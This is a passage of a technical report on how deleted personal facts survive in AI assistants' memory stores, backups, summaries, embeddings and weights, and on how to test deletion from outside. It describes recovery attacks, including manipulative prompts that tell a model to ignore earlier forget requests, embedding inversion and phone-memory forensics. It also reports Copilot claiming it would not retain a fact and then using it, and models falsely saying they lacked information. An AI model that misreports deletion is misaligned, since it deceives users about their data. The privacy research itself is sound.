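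Some vector databases eventually remove deleted records, but not by a fixed date. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells data controls for AI agents, cites the documentation for one of them, Qdrant. Qdrant marks records as deleted and later rebuilds each segment of the index without them. In the documentation's example, the rebuild happens once deleted records make up a fifth of the segment. If Ana's vector were in a segment of 10,000 vectors, it could stay there until users had deleted about 2,000 of them. A company that has promised deletion within 30 days would have to trigger the rebuild itself.

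Kelly also notes that Amazon's Bedrock service has a setting that controls whether embeddings are kept (RETAIN) or deleted (DELETE) when a developer removes their data source. The developer may have chosen the setting long before anyone asks for a deletion.

### Caches, logs, replicas and snapshots

Sun and colleagues traced where a deleted document remains in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, and wrote a program of about 450 lines to remove it from those places. They tested the program on 36 million posts (33 gigabytes), deleting either one document or 1,000 at a time.

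| Part of Elasticsearch | How long deleted text can stay | How they removed it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Until the software next merges its files | Forced a merge | Under a millisecond |
| Caches, for speed | Depends on how busy the system is | Emptied them completely | Speed fell to 50–60 per cent of normal, recovering within 8 seconds |
| Transaction log, for recovery after a crash | Until the software next flushes the log | Forced a flush | Under a millisecond |
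| Snapshots, which are full backups | No limit | Restored the snapshot, deleted the text and made a new snapshot | About 24 minutes |
| Event logs, for monitoring | No limit | Edited the log files | Under a second |
| Replicas, which are copies on other servers | As long as on the main server | – | – |

The reported merge time is under a millisecond, which is hardly long enough for software to rewrite much of a 33-gigabyte index, so an auditor should ask an engineer to search the files for the deleted text afterwards. From the other figures, thorough deletion seems practical. Only the snapshots take long, and a company could process a month's deletion requests together.

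*Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), a paper on data management, describes the idea of deleting data from caches and backups as giving "immediate nightmares to systems engineers". Sun and colleagues show that such deletion is manageable for one search engine. A company with dozens of systems would have to repeat the work for each, and some suppliers offer no delete function.

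Replicas receive a deletion almost immediately, but each has its own caches and logs. Event logs are easy to overlook because they contain users' text only under certain settings, which in Elasticsearch are the most detailed logging level and the slow query log. An engineer who turned on detailed logging in April to investigate a fault might have copied Ana's note into a file that nobody deletes. An automatic expiry date on every log would ensure that such copies are eventually deleted.

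### Deleted chats in a phone's working memory

Some assistants run entirely on the user's phone, so no company holds a copy of the chats, but a deleted chat can still survive in the phone's working memory. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) presents a recovery tool called ORISA. The researchers tested it on 10 Android apps, each with three models and two sizes of context window (the amount of recent text a model can take into account), for a total of 60 configurations.

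In each configuration, the researchers told the assistant invented project details, such as code names and PINs, until the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. They then deleted the chat in the app and copied the running app's memory. The copy still contained everything in the window and some older text. ORISA loads this material into a new session that continues the old conversation. When the researchers asked the new sessions to list the details, they recovered 46 of 94 on average. In one case, with an app called ChatterUI, they recovered 26 of 100, although only 14 had still been in the window. The paper's headline recovery rate of 169.6 per cent is measured against the details in the window, not all the planted ones.

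The attack requires access to the phone's memory while the app is still running, so it's mainly a concern for someone whose phone the police have seized. We also can't infer from it how long chats survive in the memory of a company's servers. The revived assistant can also make things up. A separate test asked about 150 details that nobody had given it, and it invented answers for 26, the same number as in the original sessions. An investigator could therefore attribute an illness to Ana that she never mentioned.

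### From the request to the last copy

The delays in purging data and expiring backups add up. Suppose a service hides a note as soon as the user deletes it, purges hidden notes after 30 days, and keeps nightly backups of its whole database for 35 days. A copy of the note could then remain in a backup until about 65 days after the user deleted it.

| Day | Date | What happens | Where the note remains |
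|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 June | The service hides Ana's note | Live database and backups |
| 1–29 | 2–30 June | Each night's backup copies the hidden note again | Live database and backups |
| 30 | 1 July | The last backup with the note runs, then the service purges the note | Backups |
| 35 | 6 July | The backup from the day of her request expires | Backups made after her request |
| 65 | 5 August | The backup of 1 July expires | Nowhere |

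The service deletes the last copy on day 65 because it makes the last backup containing the note on day 30 and keeps it for 35 days. A user who read only that "backups are kept for 35 days" would expect the note to be gone on 6 July, a month too early. The timeline leaves out stray bytes in free disk space, which have no set date for disappearing.

All this assumes the purge works. Among 205 European enforcement decisions on erasure, Sun and colleagues found 15 that involved systems mishandling deletion. In some, bugs silently dropped the requests, and in others somebody had set the wrong expiry date. In another 17 cases, organisations said they had deleted the data when they had done nothing.

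Google Cloud, which rents storage and computing to other companies, has published a much longer limit than 65 days. According to Sun and colleagues, it guarantees to erase all copies of data within 180 days of a request, so erasure requested on 1 June could take until 28 November. The two periods can also add up. If the invented service stored its backups with Google Cloud and deleted the last one on day 65, Google Cloud could take until day 245, 1 February of the next year, to erase its own copies.

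Whether a regulator would accept such a wait is unsettled, as the EDPB's remarks on backups show.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

A company can avoid much of this wait by encrypting notes before it stores them. Encryption turns text into apparently random data that only someone with the key can turn back. In cryptographic erasure, the company destroys every copy of the key, which makes all encrypted copies of the note unreadable at once, including those in old backups.

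The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the method in its current guideline on wiping storage media, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 version. A July 2025 draft defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so access doesn't have to be impossible. In its notes on the final version, NIST (2025) says that the guideline now allows for more types of keys, refers to an international standard for destroying them, and clarifies when a company may rely on keys that someone else manages.

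The method works only if the company has encrypted every stored copy of the note, because destroying the key does nothing to an unencrypted copy. The company must also destroy every copy of the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues, who propose a version of the method for vectors, say its security guarantee no longer applies if the key remains anywhere on disk.

NIST's guideline is about storage media, but a company can also use the method for a single note in a live database. Suppose the invented service encrypts her notes with a key of her own. Someone can read the note only while both the key and the encrypted text exist, so the last day on which it is readable is

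$$T_{\text{readable}} = \min(T_{\text{key}},\; T_{\text{text}})$$

where $T_{\text{key}}$ is the day on which the last copy of the key disappears and $T_{\text{text}}$ is the same for the encrypted note.

| What the service does with the key | Last copy of the key | Last copy of the note | Readable until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no encryption | – | Day 65 | Day 65 |
| Destroys the only copy on day 0 | Day 0 | Day 65 | Day 0 |
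| Destroys it on day 0, but keeps backups of keys for 35 days | Day 35 | Day 65 | Day 35 |
| Destroys it on day 0, but leaves a permanent copy with a third party | Never deleted | Day 65 | Day 65 |
| Destroys the only copy on day 30 | Day 30 | Day 65 | Day 30 |

Backing up the key therefore undoes some or all of the benefit. Companies still have a strong reason to do it, because losing a key by accident destroys the user's data as thoroughly as destroying the key on purpose. Keeping key backups for only a few days would be a sensible compromise. Destroying the key on day 30 lets the user undo the deletion until then, and still makes the note unreadable 35 days earlier than waiting for the backups to expire.

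If one key covers everything Ana has stored, deleting just one note is harder. The service has to re-encrypt everything else with a new key before destroying the old one, and her other notes in the old backups still become unreadable. Giving each note its own key would avoid this, but the service would then have many more keys to manage.

It also matters who else has a key. *rgpdOS* (2022) proposes an operating system that enforces the GDPR and "deletes" personal data by encrypting them so that the authorities can decrypt them but the company cannot. That is closer to blocking under Spanish law than to erasure.

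Search indexes are the hardest part to protect this way because ordinary vector search needs readable vectors. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's vectors at the moment of deletion and then destroying the key. In their test, this reduced the recovery of personal details to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. But it can't protect copies made earlier, including nightly backups of an unencrypted index. In the invented service, Ana's vector would remain readable in the backups until day 35, even though the key was destroyed on day 0.

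They also warn that if the software keeps its keys in SQLite, an ordinary delete command can leave a key recoverable. SNIA (2024), the storage industry's association, asks in a presentation how anyone could prove that all copies of a key are gone. The company would have to answer that for Ana's key too, because one forgotten copy would make her note readable again for as long as any encrypted copy of the note exists.

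## Deleting what was derived from the fact

Suppose the company has deleted the note "User has epilepsy", Ana's message of 2 March, and all their backups. The memory summary may still mention a seizure condition, and the April plan still avoids night driving. A reader or the assistant may work out the diagnosis again from these and the neurologist's appointment in her calendar.

### Copies in summaries

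Chen and colleagues tested how often a summary keeps information that its source no longer contains. They planted canaries, unique invented strings whose reappearance proves that a system kept them. Each canary was a sentence giving a "private session token" such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. The researchers hid three in each test conversation, using messages that the test questions didn't depend on. The codes came from about 5.6 billion possibilities, so a model was very unlikely to produce one by chance.

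The researchers then applied one of five deletion modes and tried to get the codes back. They asked for the code directly, asked what the assistant recalled about the user, and told it to print its memory as if for a developer. The table gives the results for a memory that stores a summary of each session's key facts.

| Deletion mode | Original messages | Summaries | Recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Recovered, GPT-4o-mini |
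|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as a control | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% | 20% |
| Raw text only | Code removed, embeddings unchanged | Unchanged | 21% | 22% |
| Raw text, then new summaries | Code removed, embeddings recomputed | Rewritten from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% |
| Full purge | Code removed, embeddings recomputed, empty entries dropped | Same treatment | 0% | 0% |
| Tombstone | Code replaced with a redaction marker, embeddings recomputed | Same treatment | 0% | 0% |

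Deleting only the raw text worked no better than deleting nothing. When the system kept no summaries, the same deletion brought recovery of the fact to zero, so the summaries account for all of the recovery. The deletion test covered only 50 conversations, so a method that fails in up to about 6 per cent of conversations could still have produced these zeros.

The 20 per cent figure is probably too low for a fact such as a diagnosis. Before any deletion, the researchers could recover 79 per cent of the codes from Gemma's raw messages but only 21 per cent from its summaries, because the summaries left out most of these meaningless strings. In the same study, summaries kept ordinary personal facts almost as well as the raw messages did. Chen and colleagues also counted only exact reappearances, so they would have missed a summary that changed "epilepsy" to "a seizure condition".

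In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found more copies. They planted invented door codes and names in long conversations and had a language model write the memories. Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly into at least one memory, and a smaller model from the same family copied 14 of 35. Ameur and colleagues also read Mem0's code and found that in version 2.2.1, the DELETE command writes the deleted note's text to a separate history table.

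Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran every test in *AfterDeleteBench* twice, once with an assistant that had received the secret and once with one that had not, to rule out lucky guesses. After they deleted the source message, a single question recovered the secret from the first assistant in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. Their summaries repeated the messages word for word, so the result shows what a model does with a surviving copy but not how often copies survive.

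The full purge and the tombstone both depend on finding a known string, which is easy for XQ7-VIOLET-3829 but much harder for a diagnosis that people can describe in dozens of ways. Rewriting the summary from the remaining chats avoids this search only if those chats, which include all of the assistant's replies to Ana, no longer reveal the diagnosis.

### Answers written with the fact in view

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that an assistant can recover a deleted fact from its own earlier answers. In August 2026, a test user told Gemini that they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris by name but left Gemini's answers about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre. When the user then asked for a job application paragraph naming their preferred city, Gemini named Paris.

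ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot failed in simpler ways. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it brought the fact up in the next exchange. A Copilot user removed a fact from "Saved memories" and also asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the fact, then referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. Each case is a single demonstration, so together they show that such failures happen but not how often.

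Ohrimenko's remedy is to delete a message together with every answer that the model wrote while the message was in its prompt. Let $\mathrm{context}(m')$ be the set of messages that the model received when it wrote $m'$. The dependence set of a message $m$ is then

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\; m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

The set contains the message, all answers written with it in view, all answers written with any of those answers in view, and so on until no further answer qualifies.

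Suppose Ana's history consists of eight messages, alternating between her and the assistant. In message 1 she says she has epilepsy. In message 3 she asks for help with a driving holiday, in message 5 how long to boil an egg, and in message 7 whether to book a hotel room with a bath or a shower. For each answer, the software gives the model only the earlier messages that seem relevant.

| Answer | What it contains | Messages the model received | Deleted along with message 1? |
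|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A promise to keep her epilepsy in mind | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | A plan with short stages and no night driving | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | Seven minutes for the egg | 5 | No |
| 8 | Advice to take the shower and leave the door unlocked | 1 and 7 | Yes |

The dependence set of message 1 is therefore {1, 2, 4, 8}. A search for "epilepsy" would have found only messages 1 and 2. Deleting only those two would have left the plan and the advice about the unlocked door, which together suggest that somebody may need to reach her quickly.

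If the software sent the whole conversation with every new message, answer 6, about the egg, would also have had the diagnosis in its context, and the company would have to delete it. Sending only the last five messages doesn't solve the problem. Message 8 would no longer depend directly on message 1, but its context would include the plan, which the model wrote with the diagnosis in its context.

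### What else disappears

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that keeps dependence sets small. It gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new one, and records which messages went into each answer. To delete a message, it follows those records forward to the answers that depend on it.

In one test, 100 invented people each told the system ten facts and later asked it to forget one. DeLLM answered every question about that fact correctly before the request and 2.5 per cent of them afterwards. A conventional assistant that received the whole conversation, including the request to forget, still answered 96 or 98.5 per cent correctly, depending on the model. In a second test, with longer texts about invented authors, DeLLM's accuracy on deleted facts fell to 27.5 per cent with one model and 37.5 per cent with the other. The same models scored 32.5 and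 35 per cent with no memory, so DeLLM was probably guessing. The conventional assistant's accuracy on one set of facts rose from 89 to 95 per cent after the user asked it to forget them, possibly because the requests repeated the facts.

It is harder to judge how much useful information users lose. DeLLM answered questions about the facts that users wanted to keep at least as well after deletion as before. But those facts were the users' own statements, and a dependence set contains only the deleted message and the assistant's answers. Ohrimenko doesn't report how many of those answers the system deleted. Ana would lose half of her eight messages, including a holiday plan that she may still need. Even before anyone deleted anything, DeLLM's accuracy on a benchmark of long conversations was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than that of an assistant that received everything.

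Deleting every message that resembles the request is worse. To match DeLLM's success that way, Ohrimenko had to set the similarity threshold so low that accuracy on the facts worth keeping fell from 100 to 25.8 per cent.

Ameur and colleagues did count the losses. They treat every text in the model's prompt as a source of the memory it writes, and they found that the damage depends mainly on how many original messages lie behind each memory. If users delete a random share $p$ of messages, a memory that goes back to $f$ messages survives with a probability of about

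$$(1-p)^f$$

When users delete 1 per cent of their messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance (0.99⁴) of surviving, while one based on 100 messages has a 37 per cent chance. In the experiment, deleting 1 per cent of messages destroyed 73 per cent of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8 per cent when it wrote memories from four messages at a time.

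A company can also use the remaining messages to rewrite what it lost. After the 1 per cent deletion, the session-based system's score on questions it should still have been able to answer fell from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting brought it back to 27.9. Ana could get a new coastal plan in the same way, but without the diagnosis, the plan might include a night drive.

For less sensitive uses, Ohrimenko suggests the easier option of deleting only the answers that a message strongly influenced. Ameur and colleagues tested a related approach, counting only the three most similar texts in the prompt as sources. This preserved far more memories, but the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets survived.

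All these methods need a record of what the model received each time it wrote something. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses chats into summaries without keeping this record has already destroyed the links needed to trace what to delete. If Ana's company kept no such record, it would have to rewrite her whole memory summary and treat every answer since 2 March as suspect.

### A wider deletion can still be a soft one

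Ohrimenko's definition requires that the history available to the model contain no message from the dependence set, and the paper says that marking those messages as unavailable would be enough. A company could therefore satisfy it by soft-deleting messages 1, 2, 4 and 8, without physically deleting them. Legally, this is the same situation as the Austrian archive, but with more records.

Encrypting each record with its own key isn't enough either, because the summary has a different key and stays readable after the company destroys the key to Ana's message. Ameur and colleagues designed Linera, a system that computes the key to each derived memory from the keys to all the texts behind it. Once the company destroys the key to the message of 2 March, nobody can compute the keys to the summary or the plan. Their copies in old backups become unreadable too, and the company doesn't have to find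 them first.

The researchers then gave an attacker every stored file and all current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after soft deletion, 67 when each record had an independent key, and none with Linera. Linera can't delete a readable copy that someone exported before the deletion request, or a second message in which Ana repeats the diagnosis.

### Facts that no record states

A dependence set begins with a message that states the fact, so it misses hints Ana gave independently. Ohrimenko acknowledges that DeLLM doesn't track links between a user's own messages, such as "I live in Paris" and a later remark about running beside the Seine.

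Zhang and colleagues built MemCut, their collection of 456 invented secrets, around this problem. For each secret they list the disclosure $D$, meaning the messages that state it, and every smallest combination of other messages that implies it. They call each such combination a sufficient set, $S$, and the collection of them $\mathcal{S}$. Deleting a set of messages $X$ forgets the secret when

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \;\text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

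The deletion has to remove every statement of the secret and at least one message from every combination that implies it.

Suppose three of Ana's messages don't mention epilepsy. In A, she asks for a reminder about her neurology appointment. In B, she asks for a daily reminder to take lamotrigine, which doctors prescribe for epilepsy but also for bipolar disorder. In C, she asks how long people have to stop driving after a blackout. If any two of these messages are enough to identify the condition, the sufficient sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}.

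If the company deletes A, it breaks the first two combinations, but B and C together still give her away. If it deletes A and B, it breaks them all. So it must delete two of the three, along with the message of 2 March, and Ana can keep whichever one she needs most.

Each secret in MemCut has about eight supporting messages and an average of 16 sufficient sets, meaning sets of messages that are enough to infer it. Deleting three well-chosen messages typically breaks up every sufficient set, and no secret needs more than five deletions. But choosing the right messages is difficult. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that a firm their company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife. The inference has four links, including the hiring, the ownership and the marriage, and two messages support each link. An automated clean-up deleted two relevant messages, but they supported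 different links, so each link still had at least one message and the secret could still be inferred.

### What the assistant finds and what remains

Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting in two ways. For native recovery, they ask about the secret and let the assistant search its own memory. For residual recovery, they skip the search and give the same model everything still stored that came from the disclosure or the supporting messages. The gap between the two, as a share of residual recovery, indicates how much a user would miss by only questioning the assistant.

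They tried three deletion methods on five memory systems, each with four language models. The simplest method removes the disclosure and everything the system derived from it. The second, ranked clean-up, then searches memory with the user's request and deletes the ten closest messages. In the third, guided clean-up, a language model reads the 20 closest messages and picks ten to delete.

| Method | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Share missed by asking the assistant |
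|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 48–96% | 94–100% | 0–52% |
| Disclosure only | 17–77% | 85–99% | 18–82% |
| Ranked clean-up | 10–44% | 48–86% | 32–86% |
| Guided clean-up | 4–33% | 39–76% | 41–92% |

The best method left 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets recoverable, although ten deletions would have been enough to make each one unrecoverable. With one system that simply stores each message, the assistant revealed 10.3 per cent of the secrets after guided clean-up, but 44.3 per cent could still be recovered from the stored messages. About three quarters of the surviving secrets would therefore have looked forgotten to a user who checked by asking the assistant.

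The residual figures come from tests that favoured anyone trying to recover the secret. The researchers used their own annotations to pick out the surviving evidence, whereas an intruder would have to find it among nearly 3,000 messages. They also let the model choose from four possible answers, one of them correct, or decline to answer, which is easier than working out the secret unaided. Even so, models can often combine scattered pieces of information. When Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a code in separate records and supplied the rule for joining them, three models rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

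### Records that the user wants to keep

Deleting everything that hints at epilepsy would remove the appointment and tablet reminders that Ana relies on. If "forget" deleted them without telling her, it could harm her more than the note did.

The MemCut results give this objection some support. In three of the memory systems, about 64 per cent of the messages deleted by guided clean-up didn't support the secret. Deleting more messages is a poor solution. In one set of 144 secrets, raising the number of deletions from ten to 20 destroyed about ten more unrelated messages per secret and lowered residual recovery only from 52.1 to 50.7 per cent. Searching more widely helped much more. When the model chose its ten deletions from 60 candidates instead of 20, recovery fell to 39.6 per cent and fewer unrelated messages were lost.

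The objection therefore applies more to careless clean-up than to the goal of breaking an inference, which usually takes only a few deletions. It is also a good reason to let the user decide. Ohrimenko proposes showing users every message the system intends to remove, with an explanation, before removing anything. Ana could keep the tablet reminder, move the appointment to a calendar the assistant can't read, and have the plan rewritten. She might also accept the remaining hints, as long as the company has told her about them.

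### Whether erasure law reaches an inference

A conclusion becomes data that a company can erase only when it is recorded. Once the system writes "probably has a seizure disorder" in Ana's memory summary, that line is her personal data, even though she never typed it. The right to erasure covers it just as it covers the original note.

The individual hints are personal data too. The GDPR's definition of health data includes information about health care services that reveals a person's health status. That covers a neurologist's appointment and probably a reminder to take lamotrigine. Ana can ask the company to erase either. She can also argue that her request of 1 June withdrew her consent to both, though the company could reply that she still wanted the reminders.

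"No night driving" is the hardest case because, on its own, it reveals almost nothing about Ana's health. None of the decisions from Austria, Belgium or the United States concerned records that reveal a fact only in combination. A company therefore has a defensible legal position if it erases every statement of the diagnosis and everything derived from those statements, but keeps hints that Ana gave independently. It would still mislead her if it said that nobody can work out the diagnosis from what remains.

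### Turning embeddings back into text

Every summary, answer and reminder may also have an embedding, a list of numbers from which someone can sometimes reconstruct the text after the company has deleted it. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the inversion method Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the model that DeLLM uses for its searches. Using only the embeddings, they recovered 47.4 per cent of 800 short health-related prompts and 24.5 per cent of general prompts exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

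This is a far better result than Chakraborttii and colleagues got from OpenAI embeddings, where the recovered text hardly overlapped with the original. The two tests used different texts and measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but the length of the text probably matters. Elaasar and Lopes used prompts of 60 to 80 characters, many of which may have begun with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". They warn that their results don't apply to clinical notes.

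The attack took about 60 hours of training on five graphics processors, and the attacker must know which embedding model the company used. Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes candidate sentences and the attacker compares their embeddings with the stolen one. The attacker needs access to the embedding model, but no leaked examples of texts paired with their embeddings.

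The embeddings of texts derived from Ana's message also carry traces of the fact, so deleting only the original message's embedding is not enough. Ameur and colleagues gave an attacker 100 candidate sentences for each of 35 secrets, identical except for the secret. Even when the original messages and their embeddings were unreadable, the attacker could use the embeddings of the surviving memories to identify the right sentence for eight secrets, where chance would have given fewer than one. A company that rewrites a summary therefore has to compute a new embedding for it and delete the old one.

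### Facts in a model's weights

If the company trained a later model on Ana's chats, cleaning the memory store doesn't remove what that model learned. The model can still produce the forgotten fact in an answer, which the memory system then stores as a new memory. The fact can also return to the model if the company cleans the weights but later trains the model on memories that still contain it. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both routes and calls them backflow.

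Their method cleans the memory first so that the later training doesn't draw on contaminated records. The software blocks the target entries from retrieval, deletes them, and follows a dependency graph to everything derived from them. It removes derived items unless they also draw on other entries, in which case it only marks them as outdated. The method then retrains the model so that its answers to questions about the forgotten items resemble the output of an untrained model, while ordinary training on other material preserves its abilities.

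In a test with 100 medical exam questions, accuracy based on the memory store fell from 78 to 14 per cent for the forgotten items. The complete system, with its retrained weights, still answered 73 per cent of them correctly, down from 89 per cent. A medical model can work out many exam answers from general knowledge, so this score doesn't prove that the items survived. But a model couldn't work out from general knowledge that Ana has epilepsy, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would remove a private fact learned from a chat.

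The method also falls short of deletion. It marks summaries as outdated but keeps them stored, which is another soft deletion. And it trains the model to give uninformative answers, which changes what the model says but doesn't show that the information has left the weights.

Keeping a chat out of training is much easier than removing it afterwards. If the company trains its models on users' chats, it should take Ana's out of the training data as soon as she asks. That protects her only from training that starts after 1 June. A model the company trained in May could still have learned the diagnosis from her message of 2 March.

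## Testing from outside whether the fact is gone

The researchers who found surviving copies in memory stores could open those stores, but Ana can only type questions, read the answers and look at a settings page. By testing carefully, she can catch many false claims of deletion, though she can't confirm a true one.

### A test with two accounts

Ana shouldn't test with her own account and her real diagnosis. Every question about epilepsy would put the word back into her chat history, and the assistant might save it again. It's safer to open new accounts and plant a canary, an invented fact that stands in for the real one.

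1. Write down what the company promises. If its help page says that a control deletes a saved memory but leaves the chats, an answer drawn from an old chat breaks no promise. To test for full deletion, the tester must first delete every source the company lists.

2. Plant the canary in two accounts, with the same messages in both. Nobody can guess a random code, but summaries tend to drop such codes, as Chen and colleagues found. A natural sentence with an invented name works better, such as "Dr Quillory Vantreese diagnosed my epilepsy." If the name reappears later, a lucky guess is practically ruled out. Both accounts should also receive a few unrelated facts, such as a sister's name and a nut allergy.

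3. Ask only one account to forget. The other, the control account, gets a harmless message of similar length on the same day. If the control account can't name the doctor later either, the assistant never stored the name or has lost it for some other reason, and silence in the first account means nothing.

4. Wait until the company's stated deadline has passed. If it allows itself 30 days, a leak on day 3 may only mean that it hasn't finished.

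5. Ask in fresh chats and vary the wording. In the old chat, the model can still read the canary in its prompt, so its answers there say nothing about memory. The tester can ask for the doctor's name, ask what the assistant knows about the user's health, or set a task in which the name would be useful. One wording may miss an entry that another finds. None of the questions should contain the name, because the assistant could simply repeat it.

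6. Ask about the unrelated facts. If the sister's name and the allergy are gone too, the assistant may have wiped its whole memory, or it may be refusing every personal question.

7. Repeat the questions in both accounts some weeks later. A rebuilt summary, a restored backup or a change of model can bring a fact back.

A third account that never received the canary helps in testing facts an assistant could guess, such as the diagnosis itself, and in detecting an assistant that no longer mentions a fact but still uses it. Suppose the tester asks for ten driving holidays in the account where the assistant was told to forget the epilepsy and ten in the account where it was never mentioned. Nine of the first ten plans avoid night driving, compared with one of the second ten. If the accounts didn't really differ, a gap at least that large in that direction would turn up about once in 1,800 tests,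 so the assistant has probably kept the diagnosis or something derived from it.

The test also changes what it measures, because most assistants save the tester's questions and their own answers. Once the assistant has named the doctor in one chat, it may retrieve the name from that chat later, so only the first leak in an account is clean evidence. Spreading the questions over several pairs of accounts limits the problem.

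One more check is best left until last because it reintroduces the canary. Using the same account, the tester tells the assistant about Dr Vantreese again, and also about an invented dentist. If the assistant saves the dentist but repeatedly fails to save the doctor, it has probably kept something that lets it recognise the doctor's name. That could be a suppression list the user agreed to, or an instruction that quotes the supposedly deleted fact.

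### How memory systems did on BEMULA

Xie and colleagues built a much larger version of this test into BEMULA, their benchmark of requests to forget. Language models wrote its 50 long conversations between invented users and an assistant. The conversations span 746 sessions and include 135 requests to forget. Some requests concern a single fact, such as a medical check-up. Others cover several facts, a whole category such as finances, everything from a certain month, or a conclusion that the assistant could draw from other facts. Still others replace an old fact with a new one.

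Each conversation has an otherwise identical control version in which small talk replaces the request and the assistant's confirmation. The benchmark's 1,742 questions fall into five groups.

| Group | Questions | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 224 | Whether the system knows the fact in the control version |
| Efficacy | 224 | Whether it reports the fact as unavailable after the request, or gives the new value if the user replaced it |
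| Preservation | 150 | Whether it still knows facts that nobody asked it to forget |
| Relearning | 114 | Whether it can learn a new fact of the same kind |
| Attack | 1,030 | Whether indirect or manipulative questions bring the fact back |

A system generally earns credit for forgetting only if it knew the fact in the control version. Without this rule, a system that remembered nothing would get a perfect score.

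The researchers tested six memory systems with up to three language models each, and two of the models with the whole chat history in the prompt instead of a separate memory, for 19 combinations in all. A request passed only if the system correctly answered every question about it and the three preservation questions for that conversation, about 15 questions on average. The best combination, the memory software LangMem with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed 2 of the 135 requests (1.5 per cent), and 16 of the 19 combinations passed none.

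The pass rate makes the systems look somewhat worse than they are. A system gets credit for resisting an attack only if the same attack succeeds in the control version, and a typical request comes with seven or eight attacks. If each of eight attacks worked in the control version 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, even a system that forgot perfectly would pass on only 27 per cent of requests. So a pass rate of 1.5 per cent doesn't mean that the other 98.5 per cent of the facts leaked.

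The efficacy scores don't have this problem, and they are also low, ranging from 7.1 to 53.6 per cent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the three models under test, graded all the answers, including its own. A human who checked 100 of the grades agreed with 98. The conversations are invented and come from a single process, so real users' requests might be easier or harder. The results apply to software that developers build into assistants, not to finished products such as ChatGPT or Claude.

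### Why the requests failed

Most deletion requests had no effect on the stored facts. The simplest system files the request as another message. LightMem changes old entries only in separate runs outside the conversation, and SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them. Mem0 can delete entries, but only if its own software classifies a message as a deletion request, which it rarely did. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0's efficacy was 8.5 per cent, and it failed every request about a single fact. Its wrong answers usually stated the fact word for word. This failure is the easiest to recognise in a test with two accounts, because the assistant names the doctor in both.

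Some systems deleted too much. LangMem was the only memory system tested that could remove notes on request during a conversation, though the researchers had to switch that function on because it is off by default. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it reached an efficacy of 37.9 per cent but kept only 20.0 per cent of the facts that nobody had asked it to forget. Among those it deleted was a user's street address. Poor storage explains part of the loss, since LangMem knew only about half of the target facts even in the control version. With DeepSeek's model, it was far more selective, scoring 40.6 per cent for efficacy and 74.0 for preservation.

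An assistant can also refuse to answer without deleting anything. When DeepSeek's model had the whole chat in its prompt, it failed 81 of the 150 preservation questions. In 66 of those failures, it said that it didn't have the information, although it was in the prompt. Over-deletion looks the same to a user at first. The tester can sometimes tell them apart by rephrasing the question, because a different wording may get the assistant to reveal a fact it still has, but not one that was deleted.

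Replacing a fact appeared to work much better than deleting one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time. But the old value often remained in storage, and no system scored above 30.5 per cent against attacks aimed at the old value. If Ana corrected her diagnosis to migraines, the assistant would probably answer "migraines" when she asked, and she might think the old diagnosis had been deleted.

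### What an instruction achieves on its own

The set-up that puts the whole chat in the prompt gives direct evidence about suppression by instruction, because the model has nothing to delete and can only follow the request.

| | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the fact in the control version | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| Efficacy after the request | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Kept unrelated facts | 73.3% | 46.0% |
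| Credit for resisting attacks, all types | 27.6% | 32.9% |
| Credit for resisting attacks that told it to ignore earlier requests | 9.7% | 25.2% |

Leakage accounts for only part of the remaining share, because the models failed to recall some of the facts even in the control version. Still, an instruction that works about a quarter or half of the time is a poor way to protect a diagnosis. DeepSeek's model scored higher partly by refusing more questions of every kind. Both models did worst against attacks that told them to disregard the user's earlier wishes. Only suppression by instruction has this weakness, because a later instruction can't bring back a deleted record.

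Companies might do better than these figures. In BEMULA, the request is an ordinary message somewhere in a conversation of up to 379,000 tokens (word fragments). A company could repeat the request at the top of every prompt, where the model is less likely to overlook it.

The score of 53.6 per cent is also the highest efficacy of all 19 combinations, so the set-up that appeared to forget the most when tested from outside was one that couldn't delete anything.

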